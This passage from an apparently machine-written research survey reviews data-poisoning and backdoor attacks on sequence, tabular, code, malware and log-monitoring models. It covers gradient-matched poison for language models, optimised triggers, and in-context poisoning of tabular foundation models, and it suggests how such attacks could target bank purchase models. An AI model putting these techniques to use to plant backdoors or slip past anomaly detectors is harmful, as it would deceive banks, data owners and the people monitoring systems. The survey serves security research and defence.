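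Low temperatures remain a problem even with noise. Most draws give almost no gradient, but a near-tie between two codes can give a slope as high as $0.25/\tau$, or 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. Jang and colleagues started at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, stopping above zero. They also tried a "straight-through" version, in which the model receives only the winning token but the gradient comes from the mixture. This avoids impossible blends, but the gradient no longer matches the input the model received. On a model of handwritten digits with internal ten-way choices, the straight-through version ended with a loss of 107.8, compared with 101.5 for the ordinary version.

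In 2021, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* applied the mixture to evasion. The attack learns a table of logits $\Theta$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, and then draws real sentences from it. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the objective, which in simplified notation is

$$L(\Theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{attack}}\big]+\lambda_{1}\,L_{\text{fluency}}+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{similarity}} .$$

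The fluency term is high when a language model assigns the text low probability, and the similarity term is meant to keep the meaning close to the original. The similarity term has no natural counterpart for purchases, but the fluency term does, since a model that predicts the next event can score how likely a history is.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ need tuning. *SPARTA* (2025), which used this attack as a baseline, reports that the search for good settings took about 31 hours on 24 GPUs. An attack on a small bank model should take much less compute, because the table of logits for two appended purchases and 344 codes has 688 entries, compared with 61,044 for two tokens from a language model's vocabulary of 30,522.

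### Putting validity into the objective

Computer code has stricter rules than a list of purchases. A variable must keep the same name wherever it appears, and two variables normally cannot share a name. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds these rules into a search for poisoned training examples. The attack renames the variables in Python functions and pairs the renamed code with a fixed wrong output, such as the function name "load_data". A model trained on these examples should then give that output for code renamed in the same way.

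Each position where a variable occurs gets a Gumbel-softmax mixture, and tokens that are not valid names get no weight. The objective is

$$L=L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{consistency}}+L_{\text{diversity}}),\qquad \lambda=0.1 .$$

The consistency term rises when the mixtures for one variable differ between positions, and the diversity term rises when two variables have similar mixtures. Neither term guarantees valid code, because gradient descent can accept a small violation if it makes the attack stronger. After the search, Chang and colleagues average the mixtures for each variable, draw one name from the average, and use it everywhere. They draw again if two variables receive the same name. The penalties steer the search towards solutions that this repair should change only slightly.

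At a 5% poison rate, the attack succeeded on average 77% to 95% of the time against one model that suggests function names, depending on the victim's training data. These averages include attacks using surrogates trained on different code collections from the victim's. The best earlier attack of this kind, which used greedy search, succeeded 68% to 91% of the time.

The soft tokens account for only part of that difference. When Chang and colleagues replaced them with greedy search in their own attack, its success rate fell by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. They had also trained the surrogate to find parameters at which the loss stayed low even after a small change in the worst direction, so that the triggers would depend less on the quirks of one model. Without this step, the success rate fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points, which was the larger drop in five of six comparisons.

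For card purchases, most of the necessary rules are simple masks that keep the past events fixed and allow a mixture only at the appended positions. A system log would need something closer to the penalties for code, because many log messages can only follow certain others.

### Matching the gradient of an absent behaviour

The same soft tokens can be used to design poison that teaches a behaviour without showing it. Suppose an attacker wants a low loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ on histories that end in a trigger, but no training example may contain the trigger. If the victim takes one training step of size $\eta$ on the poison $P$, the attacker's loss becomes approximately

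$$L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(P)\big)\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(P).$$

For gradients of a given length, the loss falls fastest when the poison's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from the forbidden examples. Training on the poison then moves the model's parameters as training on the forbidden examples would, even if the poison looks nothing like them.

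Wallace and colleagues built an early text version in 2020, using the one-step approximation and ranked swaps. They began with examples that contained the trigger phrase and replaced tokens until none of the phrase remained. Besides film reviews, they attacked a language model trained on online conversations. With 150 poison examples, nearly 20% of the texts it wrote after "Apple iPhone" were negative. Up to 150 poison examples also made a German-to-English translation model produce "hot coffee" instead of "iced coffee" in more than 40% of tests, although these examples could still include the word "coffee". When the poison contained the full phrase, the translation attack worked every time with just over 30 examples.

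Bouaziz and colleagues made the agreement between gradients the objective itself in *Winter Soldier* (2025). For a secret $s$ and a poison text $x$, they maximised

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(s),\,\nabla_\theta L(x)\big),$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. The gradients here had one entry for each parameter of the model, so at least 135 million.

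Their purpose was to trace the use of a dataset. A publisher who suspects that a company will train on its texts adds poison before releasing them. The publisher chooses a secret prompt of random tokens and a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens. If the company's model later ranks the response tokens unusually high after the secret prompt, it probably learned from the publisher's data. The poison is meant to be harmless, but the method could also teach a harmful response.

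Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the secret's gradient on a clean model and represented each poison token as a Gumbel-softmax mixture. After 200 optimisation steps, they drew real tokens from the mixtures and scattered the resulting texts through the training data. They trained new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, from different starting weights, on five to ten billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison; a rate of 0.003% would be 150,000 tokens in five billion.

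To test a model, the publisher counts how many response tokens appear among its $\ell$ most likely predictions. A model that never saw the poison includes any one random token with probability $\ell/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $\ell=20$ and $V=49{,}136$, it would include all five tokens of a response with probability

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^5\approx 10^{-17}.$$

The chance that an innocent model would do at least as well is called a p-value. For the largest model, with four secrets and five-token responses, it was about $10^{-55}$. An alternative that placed pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response in random text gave weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.0016.

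In tests on the 360-million-parameter model with one-token responses, the gradient-matched poison reached a p-value of $10^{-14}$ and the token pairs $10^{-4}$ at best. Inserting the complete secret worked better than either, but it has a disadvantage for the publisher, because a company can block its model from repeating training text word for word. Bouaziz and colleagues also give a p-value of $4\times10^{-15}$ for an existing test that relies on inserted secrets. That test measures the model's loss instead of counting predictions, so the gap between its p-value and $10^{-55}$ does not show that indirect poison teaches a secret better than direct insertion.

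A tiny p-value is also a much weaker result than a high attack success rate. A token can be among the 20 most likely predictions without the model ever choosing it. Its presence there is enough to trace a dataset, but an attacker who wants a bank to approve a loan must change the model's decision.

The poison worked on models of other sizes, and larger surrogates made more effective poison. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, the p-value was 0.0008 with a surrogate of the same size and $3\times10^{-11}$ with one of 1.4 billion. The publisher still had to know how the victim splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not claim that the method transfers to a different vocabulary. This would be an obstacle with bank models, because each company codes its events differently.

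Scaling is another obstacle. A related problem in federated learning is to reconstruct a participant's private text from a training gradient they have shared, by searching for an input whose gradient matches it. *TIGER* (2026) notes that direct optimisation of this kind often scales poorly to large language models and larger batches. A single-layer recurrent network would be far easier to handle.

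The tracing test would need adjusting for purchases. With about a thousand merchant codes, an innocent model that predicts the next event would include a random code in its top 20 about 2% of the time. The probability of five hits in a row would be $3\times10^{-9}$, which is small but much larger than for text. A churn classifier has only two possible outputs, so an innocent model would match a random secret label half the time. To get a p-value of one in a million, the owner would need 20 secret histories, and the model would have to give the secret label for every one.

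### Editing a compressed version of the history

An attacker can also avoid optimising tokens directly by using a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses a sequence into a short list of continuous numbers, and its decoder network turns such a list back into a sequence. The attacker can make small changes to the list and then use the decoder to produce real events.

Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders*, tried this on eleven event logs from loan applications, building permits and hospital treatment for sepsis. The attacks were evasion only. The models predicted outcomes, such as whether a loan application would be accepted. The encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each compressed number. The main attack drew random variations,

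$$z=\mu+\epsilon\,\sigma,$$

with $\epsilon$ from a bell curve, decoded them, and kept the result whose compressed form was closest to the original. A second attack used the classifier's gradient to move the compressed list across the decision boundary.

Random variation changed 50.2% of predictions on average, and the gradient attack changed 33.2%. These averages are not directly comparable, because the gradient attack worked only on the recurrent network, while random variation covered four kinds of model. Replacing only the last event changed 12.2% of predictions.

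Small changes to the compressed list often became large changes to the events. The loan histories averaged 31 events before the attack and 39 after it. Turning one into the other took about 31 insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps of neighbouring events, and usually only the first four events matched. After so many changes, the true outcome might well be different, and then a changed prediction would not be a mistake. Stevens and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a separate autoencoder for each outcome, but that does not show that an edited application would have had the same result.

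Much of the change may have come from the autoencoder itself. Three further attacks altered the last event, three events or all events, and then passed the history through the encoder and decoder. On the loan data, all three changed 66% of predictions and needed about 31 edits, the same as random variation. Since the number of events altered first made no difference, the decoder was probably rewriting the history in every case. Passing unaltered histories through the autoencoder would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

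*SPARTA* takes a similar route for text, searching for paraphrases in an autoencoder's compressed space. Wallace and colleagues describe a precedent in poisoning, a 2020 backdoor in text classifiers that an attacker activates by altering the input with an autoencoder. A version for event sequences would require write access to the stored data, because the decoder rewrites the whole history and a cardholder can only append to it.

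### Experiments missing for event sequences

Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to optimise a backdoor trigger or training poison for event sequences. The most useful first experiment would leave the labels correct and compare three triggers on the churn data at the same poison rate: the rarest code, the code selected by a gradient method, and the best of all 344 codes, found by retraining a model for each. At the earlier estimate of one minute per model, the exhaustive search would take about six hours. The comparison would show how much the best code improves the attack over the rarest one, and how much of that improvement the gradient method achieves.

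Gradient matching should be tested separately, with no trigger in any poisoned history. If the attack succeeded much more often on the poisoned model than on a clean model given the same triggered histories, that would show the method can do more than leave a statistical trace. The test should also include a detector like the one that flagged the purchases Fursov and colleagues appended, because optimised tokens have tended to look strange in text.

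The attacker also has to choose amounts and times. Fursov and colleagues drew each amount from a distribution instead of optimising it along with the code. If a model reads the amount as a number, the attacker could use one gradient to adjust both the amount and the mixture of codes. A model like PRAGMA turns amounts into tokens, so the attacker would need a second mixture over the amount buckets, and a real shop would have to be able to produce the chosen code and amount together.

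## Recoding categories as numbers

Soft tokens give every code in the vocabulary its own adjustable weight. CatBack, an attack on tabular data that Tajalli and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, more simply places all the categories of a field on a single number line. The attacker can then optimise one number per field, much as they would adjust a pixel in an image.

### Why one-hot columns block a shared perturbation

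Many models use one-hot encoding for categories, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. If a field has four categories, A to D, then A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose an attacker wants a shared perturbation, which is one list of numbers added to every row. Adding (−1, 0, 0, 1) changes A to D, but adding it to B gives (−1, 1, 0, 1), which isn't a category. The numbers needed depend on the category already in the row.

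The attacker could instead overwrite the field with D in every poisoned row, whatever the encoding, but those rows would then all have the same value, and the attacker would again have to choose it from the categories without a gradient. Tajalli and colleagues wanted a single perturbation that gradient descent could find for numerical and categorical fields together, and that could leave different rows with different values. Earlier attacks on tables had mostly used triggers in numerical fields.

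### A number line ordered by frequency

If a category occurs $c$ times and the most common category in its field occurs $c_{\max}$ times, CatBack gives it the number

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

The most common category gets 0, and a category that occurs only once gets 1. For four categories with counts of 101, 51, 51 and 1, the encoding works out as follows:

| Category | Count | First number | Final number | Category after adding 0.5 |
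|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B | 51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | D |
| C | 51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | D |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | D |

B and C tie, so 0.50 could not be converted back to a single category. To separate them, the method takes the smallest gap between different numbers, here 0.5, and finds its first nonzero decimal place. It then adds 0.01, one unit of the next decimal place, to the second category in alphabetical order.

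The last column shows the effect of a shared perturbation of 0.5. A moves to 0.50, which is B, and B moves to 1, which is D. C becomes 1.01 and D becomes 1.5, and the method clips both to the maximum of 1. The method rounds results that fall between two categories to the nearest one. For example, a perturbation of −0.5 moves C to 0.01, which is rounded to A.

To find the perturbation $\delta$, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the encoded table and takes rows that don't belong to the target class. Gradient descent then minimises the average over those rows of

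$$-\log f_t(\hat x)+\beta\lVert \hat x-m\rVert_1+\lambda\lVert \hat x-m\rVert_2^2,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),$$

where $f_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the attacker's class, $m$ holds the most common value of each field, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1. The first term makes the surrogate favour the attacker's class, and the other two keep the altered rows close to common values. Tajalli and colleagues say that the middle term also limits how many fields change. As written, though, it measures the distance from the most common value, so changing a rare category to the commonest one lowers the penalty.

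Finally, the attacker adds $\delta$ to a random share of the training rows, changes their labels to the target class and converts the numbers back to categories. The victim receives an ordinary-looking table and can encode it in any way.

### Nearness without similarity

On this scale, B and C are neighbours only because each occurs 51 times. If the field held merchant codes, a small change in value could replace the code for wig shops with the code for an unrelated business that is just as rare. The surrogate's loss may jump between such neighbours, so its slope at one is a poor predictor of the loss at the other.

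The order still carries some information that matters to an attacker. A positive step always leads to a rarer category, and rarity affects how easily a model learns a trigger and how easily a defender notices it.

The spacing would be a problem for purchases because most codes would fall in the last hundredth of the scale, where a tiny step skips many of them. For example, if the most common code occurs 100,000 times, a code that occurs 1,000 times gets 0.990 and one that occurs 100 times gets 0.999. Using the logarithm of the count would spread the codes out but would not put similar shops together.

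The arbitrary order did little harm to ordinary accuracy. Tajalli and colleagues trained four models on each of three tables with categories. In 11 of the 12 cases, accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the better of two standard encodings, and in the other it was 4.8 points lower. These results are reassuring for census fields such as race and relationship, but a field with several hundred codes would be a harder test.

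### Attack success and margins over earlier methods

Tajalli and colleagues attacked three neural networks for tabular data (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Decision trees provide no gradient, so for XGBoost they used a perturbation optimised on TabNet. The table gives the range of attack success rates across models and target classes at a 1% poison rate.

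| Dataset | Rows | Numerical fields | Categorical fields | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32,561 | 5 | 7 | 83–99% |
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 6 | 9 | 85–99% |
| Forest cover | 588,892 | 10 | 44 | 99.9–100% |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 30 | 0 | 99.7–100% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0 | 95–100% |

The bank marketing range leaves out one published figure of 10.00%, probably a misprint for 100.00%, since the same attack scored 100% at a 2% poison rate. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed in most cases.

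The census and bank marketing data are the best tests of the encoding. The card fraud and HIGGS tables don't test it because they have no categories, and the forest data test it only weakly because their 44 categorical fields are yes-or-no columns for soil type and wilderness area. CatBack also had its largest leads over earlier attacks on the census and bank marketing data. At a 2% poison rate on the census data, its success rate against TabNet was 97%, compared with 53% for an adaptation of BadNets, the original image backdoor, and 2% for Tabdoor, a 2023 attack that sets three important fields to their most common values. On bank marketing, its largest leads were 15 points over BadNets and 71 over Tabdoor. Against XGBoost, however, BadNets did slightly better than CatBack on both datasets.

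These margins don't isolate the benefit of recoding categories. The BadNets trigger covered about 8% of the fields, or one of the twelve in the census data, while CatBack could shift all twelve. A version of CatBack restricted to numerical fields would be a fairer comparison. CatBack's perturbation is also designed to push a clean surrogate towards the target class, so some of its success may be ordinary evasion.

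The attack depends less on full access to the data when the dataset is large. When the attacker had only 10% of the data, success rates stayed above 99% on the three largest tables but fell to 88–95% on census income and 52–83% on bank marketing. Tajalli and colleagues also trained models on poisoned data with Google's AutoML service. The backdoor succeeded at least 97% of the time, and the service gave no warning. Most of the standard defences they tried failed.

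### From a table row to a purchase history

All these results are for single rows. Even in the card fraud data, a row is one transaction rather than a customer's history. Several parts of the method would have to change for an event sequence.

The first problem is that a position in an event sequence, unlike a table field, doesn't mean the same thing in every record. "Add 0.5 to the job field" is a consistent instruction for a table. But the third event in a purchase history may be a pharmacy visit for one customer and a hotel stay for another, so perturbing the third position would have no consistent meaning. Counting from the end helps a little, because the last position always holds the latest purchase.

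The varying length of histories is a further obstacle, because CatBack's perturbation has one number per field, while a history may contain ten events or several hundred. The attacker could perturb only the last few events or apply the same shift to every event. The second option works for any length, but it would change the whole history and disturb the patterns that the model learned from clean customers.

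The most serious difficulty is that CatBack adds a number to an existing value, but a cardholder can't edit past events and a new purchase has no existing value. The attacker instead chooses a code for the new purchase and inserts the same code into every history. The shared perturbation then becomes a fixed trigger, which was possible without recoding. With a few hundred codes, it makes more sense to test each one directly than to search a scale on which neighbouring codes have little in common.

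An insider who can edit stored histories has more freedom, but would also have to alter the target customer's record, because the trigger must be present when the bank uses the model. Converting the numbers back to categories would still be useful, because the bank's model could then look up the altered codes in its embedding table as usual.

Hospital records are an intermediate case. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, poisoned models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. The original records were event sequences, but the data they used had already been arranged in a grid of 17 measurements over 48 hours, which gave every patient's record the same length and every position a fixed meaning. Five of the measurements were categories with a natural order, such as levels on a coma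 scale, so coding them as integers gave similar values neighbouring numbers.

Joe and colleagues did not optimise their trigger. For each measurement, they estimated how its values vary together over the 48 hours, recorded this in a covariance matrix $C$, and drew a random pattern $t$ with the same kind of variation. They measured its strength by

$$d(t)=\sqrt{t^{\top}C^{-1}t},$$

which counts a change in a patient's height as large and an equally sized swing in blood pressure as small. A typical draw has a strength of about 6.9, and they scaled it down to 2. They left missing values alone, because filling them in would have made the poison conspicuous.

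With 5% of the training data poisoned and relabelled, the average success rate was 97%. The LSTM was harder to attack than the two simpler models. Joe and colleagues suspect that only the trigger values near the end of the 48 hours had much effect on it. Ermilova and colleagues similarly found that a recurrent network learned a pattern only at the very end of long histories. A cardholder still could not use this method, because it changes values throughout the record.

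### Malware triggers built from real feature values

Malware detectors often represent a file as a long list of features, such as its number of sections or the permissions it requests. Because antivirus software assigns the labels, attackers have to use clean-label poison. They add a trigger to harmless files and later put the same trigger in malware.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) avoided impossible values by using only those already found in harmless files. They chose the features with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. One strategy combined influential features with values that were rare or had little effect on the model's decision. Once the combination included three or four features, no real file matched it.

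Their other strategy greedily picked the feature and common value that pushed predictions most strongly towards "harmless", discarded all files without that value, and repeated the search among the rest. Even when the trigger used 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files matched it. A similar search in a bank's data could find codes that already occur together in ordinary histories. The codes would not have to be placed on a number line, because every step counts real examples.

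On Windows files, at a 1% poison rate, an eight-feature trigger cut a decision-tree model's detection of malware it had previously caught from 100% to less than 3%. A neural network required larger triggers. It still caught about 5% of such malware with a 32-feature trigger and less than 1% with a 128-feature trigger. However, real files are harder to alter than lists of numbers, and a tool that Severi and colleagues built to modify working programs could control only 17 of the 2,351 features. An attacker who could change only those 17 features, and who had a surrogate model of a different design and a fifth of the data, lowered detection by only about 11 percentage points at a 1% poison rate and 40 at 4%.

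Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, used gradients instead. They described Android apps by 10,000 yes-or-no features and represented the trigger by a mask $m$ with one entry per feature:

$$x^*=(1-m)\odot x+m .$$

A feature becomes 1 where the mask is 1 and keeps its value where the mask is 0. The mask starts as random numbers between 0 and 1 so that gradients can adjust it. The search alternates between improving the mask and retraining a local poisoned model, with a penalty that keeps the trigger small. This resembles the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, except that the mask switches each feature independently, whereas an event must have exactly one code.

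The attack was meant to protect only the attacker's own malware family, which would leave fewer signs of a backdoor. At a 0.1% poison rate, the trigger worked on 74% to 98% of the chosen family's samples, depending on the family, but also on 9% to 66% of other malware. To put a trigger into a working app, the attacker inserts pieces of code from harmless apps, which often switch on other features too.

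The mask can only switch features on, which suits a cardholder who can add purchases but not remove them. If a bank's model recorded only whether each merchant code was present, the method would carry over fairly directly. A sequence model also uses the order of the purchases, which the mask doesn't represent.

### Stronger values are easier to find

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues kept the trigger features fixed and changed only their values. They used a decision-tree model, a 1% poison rate and two collections of Windows files. They measured detectability by running Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers, on the poisoned training data.

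| Choice of values | Attack success, 2018 files | Poison found, 2018 files | Attack success, 2024 files | Poison found, 2024 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Weak influence, seen together in real files | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Greedy selection | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Typical harmless pattern | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

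The success rates are for models trained before any poison was removed. Filtering first would have eliminated the whole rare-value attack. Several of the other choices were only slightly weaker, and the filter left most of their poison in place. The averages come from three runs, which sometimes differed a lot. For the third row on the 2018 files, the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

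For the results in the table, the attacker poisoned harmless files that resembled malware. When the attacker chose files at random instead, the success rate for the rarest values fell from 97.9% to 77.7% on the 2018 files and from 99.1% to 15.7% on the 2024 files. *RAMP* (2026) also focuses on choosing which files to poison, whereas most earlier work tried to improve the trigger.

These results suggest that attack success alone may be a misleading way to judge rare-code triggers in purchase data. Merchant codes have no natural order, so the 95th percentile has no direct equivalent for them, although an attacker could apply it to purchase amounts. Utomo and colleagues also changed only feature lists and did not build working programs.

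### Poisoning examples that a model reads at the time of use

Tabular foundation models need no training on the user's own data. Their developers train them in advance, mostly on artificial tables. To classify a new row, the model reads it together with a set of labelled rows, called the context, and makes a prediction in one pass. Poison in the context takes effect immediately, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the result of retraining.

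In November 2026, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues planted backdoors this way in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. The models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, had to separate harmless network traffic from attacks using a context of 2,000 rows. The poisoned rows shared a pattern in a few fields and were labeled "harmless".

At a poison rate of 0.5%, or ten rows, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of triggered attack traffic as harmless on the first dataset and 100% on the second. TabICL did so for 99.7% on both. At poison rates of 2% and above, both models reached 100% on the first dataset. With a fifth of that dataset's context poisoned, they still classified at least 99.8% of clean rows correctly.

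The trigger was easy to learn because it set the chosen fields to 10 standard deviations above their average, far outside normal traffic. It never worked on an XGBoost model, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained that model on clean data, so the result is not evidence that models trained on poisoned data resist the attack. When the attacker could only choose real, correctly labelled rows near the class boundary, accuracy did not fall systematically.

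Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an attack without a trigger in the same month. The attacker knows which row the model will classify and replaces a few context rows with exact copies of it under the wrong label. On 30 datasets with contexts of up to 2,400 rows, this reversed the following shares of previously correct predictions:

| Poisoned rows | TabICL | TabPFN-3.5 |
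|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

In a context of 2,400 rows, five copies make up about 0.2% of the data. The averages for a single copy combine very different results, from 0% on some datasets to 100% on others. Correctly labeled copies reversed almost no predictions, so the false label was responsible.

TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote of the labels in the context, which shows how one row can have such an effect. When a single copy reversed a prediction, it held on average only 31% of the vote, but it also raised the vote share of genuine rows with the wrong label from 11% to 45%. Together they formed a majority.

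Trained models can be just as vulnerable. When Alparslan trained other models on the same poisoned rows, one copy reversed 98.7% of predictions in a random forest, 52% in CatBoost (also a decision-tree model) and 1.8% in logistic regression. Foundation models add a new risk if they read their context from a live database, because an attacker can insert a row just before the prediction and delete it afterwards. Comparing the row being predicted with the context found every copy in this experiment, but would miss a poisoned row that was only similar.

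Attackers can evade tabular foundation models even when the context is clean, by altering the row to be classified (Djilani, 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*). Djilani also found that attackers can use these models as surrogates for attacking random forests and XGBoost.

Both context-poisoning studies used only numerical fields, so neither tested merchant codes or ways of recoding them. To use such a model on purchase histories, a bank would first have to summarise each history in one row, for example by counting purchases of each type. An employee who can write to the table of summaries could copy an applicant's row and give the copy a false outcome. A customer could change the counts by shopping, but would not normally control the recorded outcome.

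## Poison made only of normal events

A defender can look for the simplest poison by counting codes and auditing outcomes. Counting would reveal rare triggers like those Ermilova and colleagues used, and auditing would reveal their false labels. An attacker has even fewer options with system logs. Labelled failures and intrusions are scarce, so many log monitors learn from normal sequences alone and there are no labels to swap. An attacker could add abnormal sequences and pass them off as normal, but a simple filter for known error messages might remove them.

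*Backdoor Attack Against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (Cheng and Yuan, 2024) presents a backdoor made of events that the system produces in normal operation. Cheng and Yuan call it a clean-label attack on their project page. The attacker is a company that trains the detector for a customer who can't afford the computing power. It can alter the training sequences and the loss, and the customer checks the finished model on private validation data. Someone who can only write log entries does not have this control over training.

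### Distance from the centre of normal

A one-class detector learns what normal sequences have in common and flags whatever lies too far from them. Cheng and Yuan attacked two such detectors. In the simpler one, Deep SVDD, a recurrent network $f_\theta$ turns each sequence into a vector, and $c$ is the average of the vectors for normal sequences. Training pulls those vectors towards the centre by minimising

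$$L_{\text{one-class}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_n)-c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term keeps the parameters small. The detector then calls a sequence abnormal if its distance from $c$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The other detector, OC4Seq, does the same for whole sequences and also, with a second network, for short windows within them.

The closer a sequence is to the centre, the more an attacker can alter it without detection. Suppose the threshold is a distance of 1 from the centre and an abnormal entry moves a sequence 0.5 further out. A sequence at 0.2 moves to 0.7 and still passes, while one at 0.8 moves to 1.3 and raises an alarm. An attacker therefore wants to hide abnormal entries in sequences very close to the centre, and wants each entry to move them as little as possible.

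### Positions that the detector learns to ignore

The poison consists of many altered copies of a few normal sequences. Suppose a log sequence is "connect, log in, read, close". The attacker makes copies that replace "read" with "write", "list", "copy" and so on. Since all these copies count as normal, the network learns to ignore the third entry when it falls between "connect, log in" and "close". The unchanged entries become the trigger, and the attacker can later put an abnormal entry in the third position. No abnormal entry has to appear in training, but the attack relies on the network ignoring the abnormal entry as it did the normal ones.

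Cheng and Yuan used sequences of 40 entries. They picked 50 base sequences at random and made 200 variants of each by replacing six entries with random normal ones, so the other 34 entries formed the trigger. These 10,000 variants made up a tenth of the 100,000 training sequences. In the test, they put one to six real abnormal entries in the six replaced positions.

A sequence made only of normal events can still be abnormal, because log entries depend heavily on their neighbours and a random replacement can create an order that the software would never produce. When Cheng and Yuan plotted the vectors from a clean Deep SVDD model, the variants lay far from the centre of the normal data. Someone who screened the training set with a clean detector might therefore notice them. Detection is not a great risk for a contractor whose customer never sees the altered data, but it would be for an attacker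 who had to insert the variants into a log that others inspect.

### Two additions to the training objective

The variants alone do not guarantee that an abnormal entry will pass, so Cheng and Yuan added two terms to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{one-class}}+\alpha\,\lVert c_p-c\rVert-\beta\, I,\qquad \alpha=\beta=0.5 .$$

Here $c_p$ is the average vector of the variants, and the term with $\alpha$ pulls it towards the centre of the normal sequences. On its own, this term constrains only the average. For example, two variants at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ average to $(0,0)$, although both may be well outside the threshold. The ordinary loss also pulls in each variant separately, because the variants are in the training set.

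The term with $\beta$ ties each variant to the base sequence it came from. $I$ estimates their mutual information, meaning how much the vector of one reveals about the vector of the other. A small extra network gives a score $M$ to pairs of vectors, based on the squared differences between them, and

$$I=\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-M)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[\mathrm{sp}(M)\big],\qquad \mathrm{sp}(z)=\ln(1+e^z).$$

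A matched pair is a variant with its own base, and a mismatched pair is a variant with some other sequence. If the extra network can't distinguish them and scores every pair 0, $I$ is −1.39. If it scores matched pairs 3 and mismatched pairs −3, $I$ rises to −0.10, close to its maximum of 0. Because the loss subtracts $I$, training favours vectors that make the two kinds of pair easy to distinguish. A variant's vector then depends mainly on the 34 entries the variant shares with its base.

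In the plots, each term alone either brought the variants near the centre or linked them to their bases, and using the two terms together achieved both effects. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased the success rate slightly. Raising $\beta$ generally increased the success rate until it levelled off, although for OC4Seq on one log it began to fall once $\beta$ exceeded 0.6.

Cheng and Yuan always kept one of the two extra loss terms on when they varied the other. They compared the results with a model trained only on normal sequences, without the variants or the extra terms. These experiments don't show how well the variants would work under the ordinary loss, which an attacker with access only to the data would need to know.

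### Clean detectors already miss most single insertions

The logs came from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L (BGL) and Thunderbird. The table shows the percentage of tampered sequences that each detector accepted as normal, by number of abnormal entries. For the poisoned models, this percentage is the attack success rate.

| Detector and log | Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
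| Deep SVDD, BGL | Clean | 98.47 | 98.79 | 96.67 | 91.92 | 75.83 | 40.86 |
| | Poisoned | 98.58 | 98.32 | 97.98 | 97.29 | 94.29 | 86.95 |
| Deep SVDD, Thunderbird | Clean | 99.94 | 97.15 | 86.51 | 64.22 | 39.04 | 14.20 |
| | Poisoned | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.03 | 94.91 | 86.98 |
| OC4Seq, BGL | Clean | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.00 | 98.00 | 98.00 | 32.65 |
| | Poisoned | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.77 | 98.89 | 95.02 | 82.41 |
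| OC4Seq, Thunderbird | Clean | 80.17 | 41.82 | 5.05 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Poisoned | 94.67 | 91.87 | 84.57 | 66.84 | 35.49 | 11.48 |

With one abnormal entry, the backdoor made almost no difference in three of the four cases, because the clean detectors already accepted more than 98% of the sequences. It helps when the attacker needs several abnormal entries close together. With six, it raised the share of sequences that Deep SVDD accepted from 41% to 87% on BGL and from 14% to 87% on Thunderbird. OC4Seq on Thunderbird was the only clean detector that reliably caught small insertions. The backdoor raised its acceptance rate most at three entries, from 5% to 85%, and mostly failed at six.

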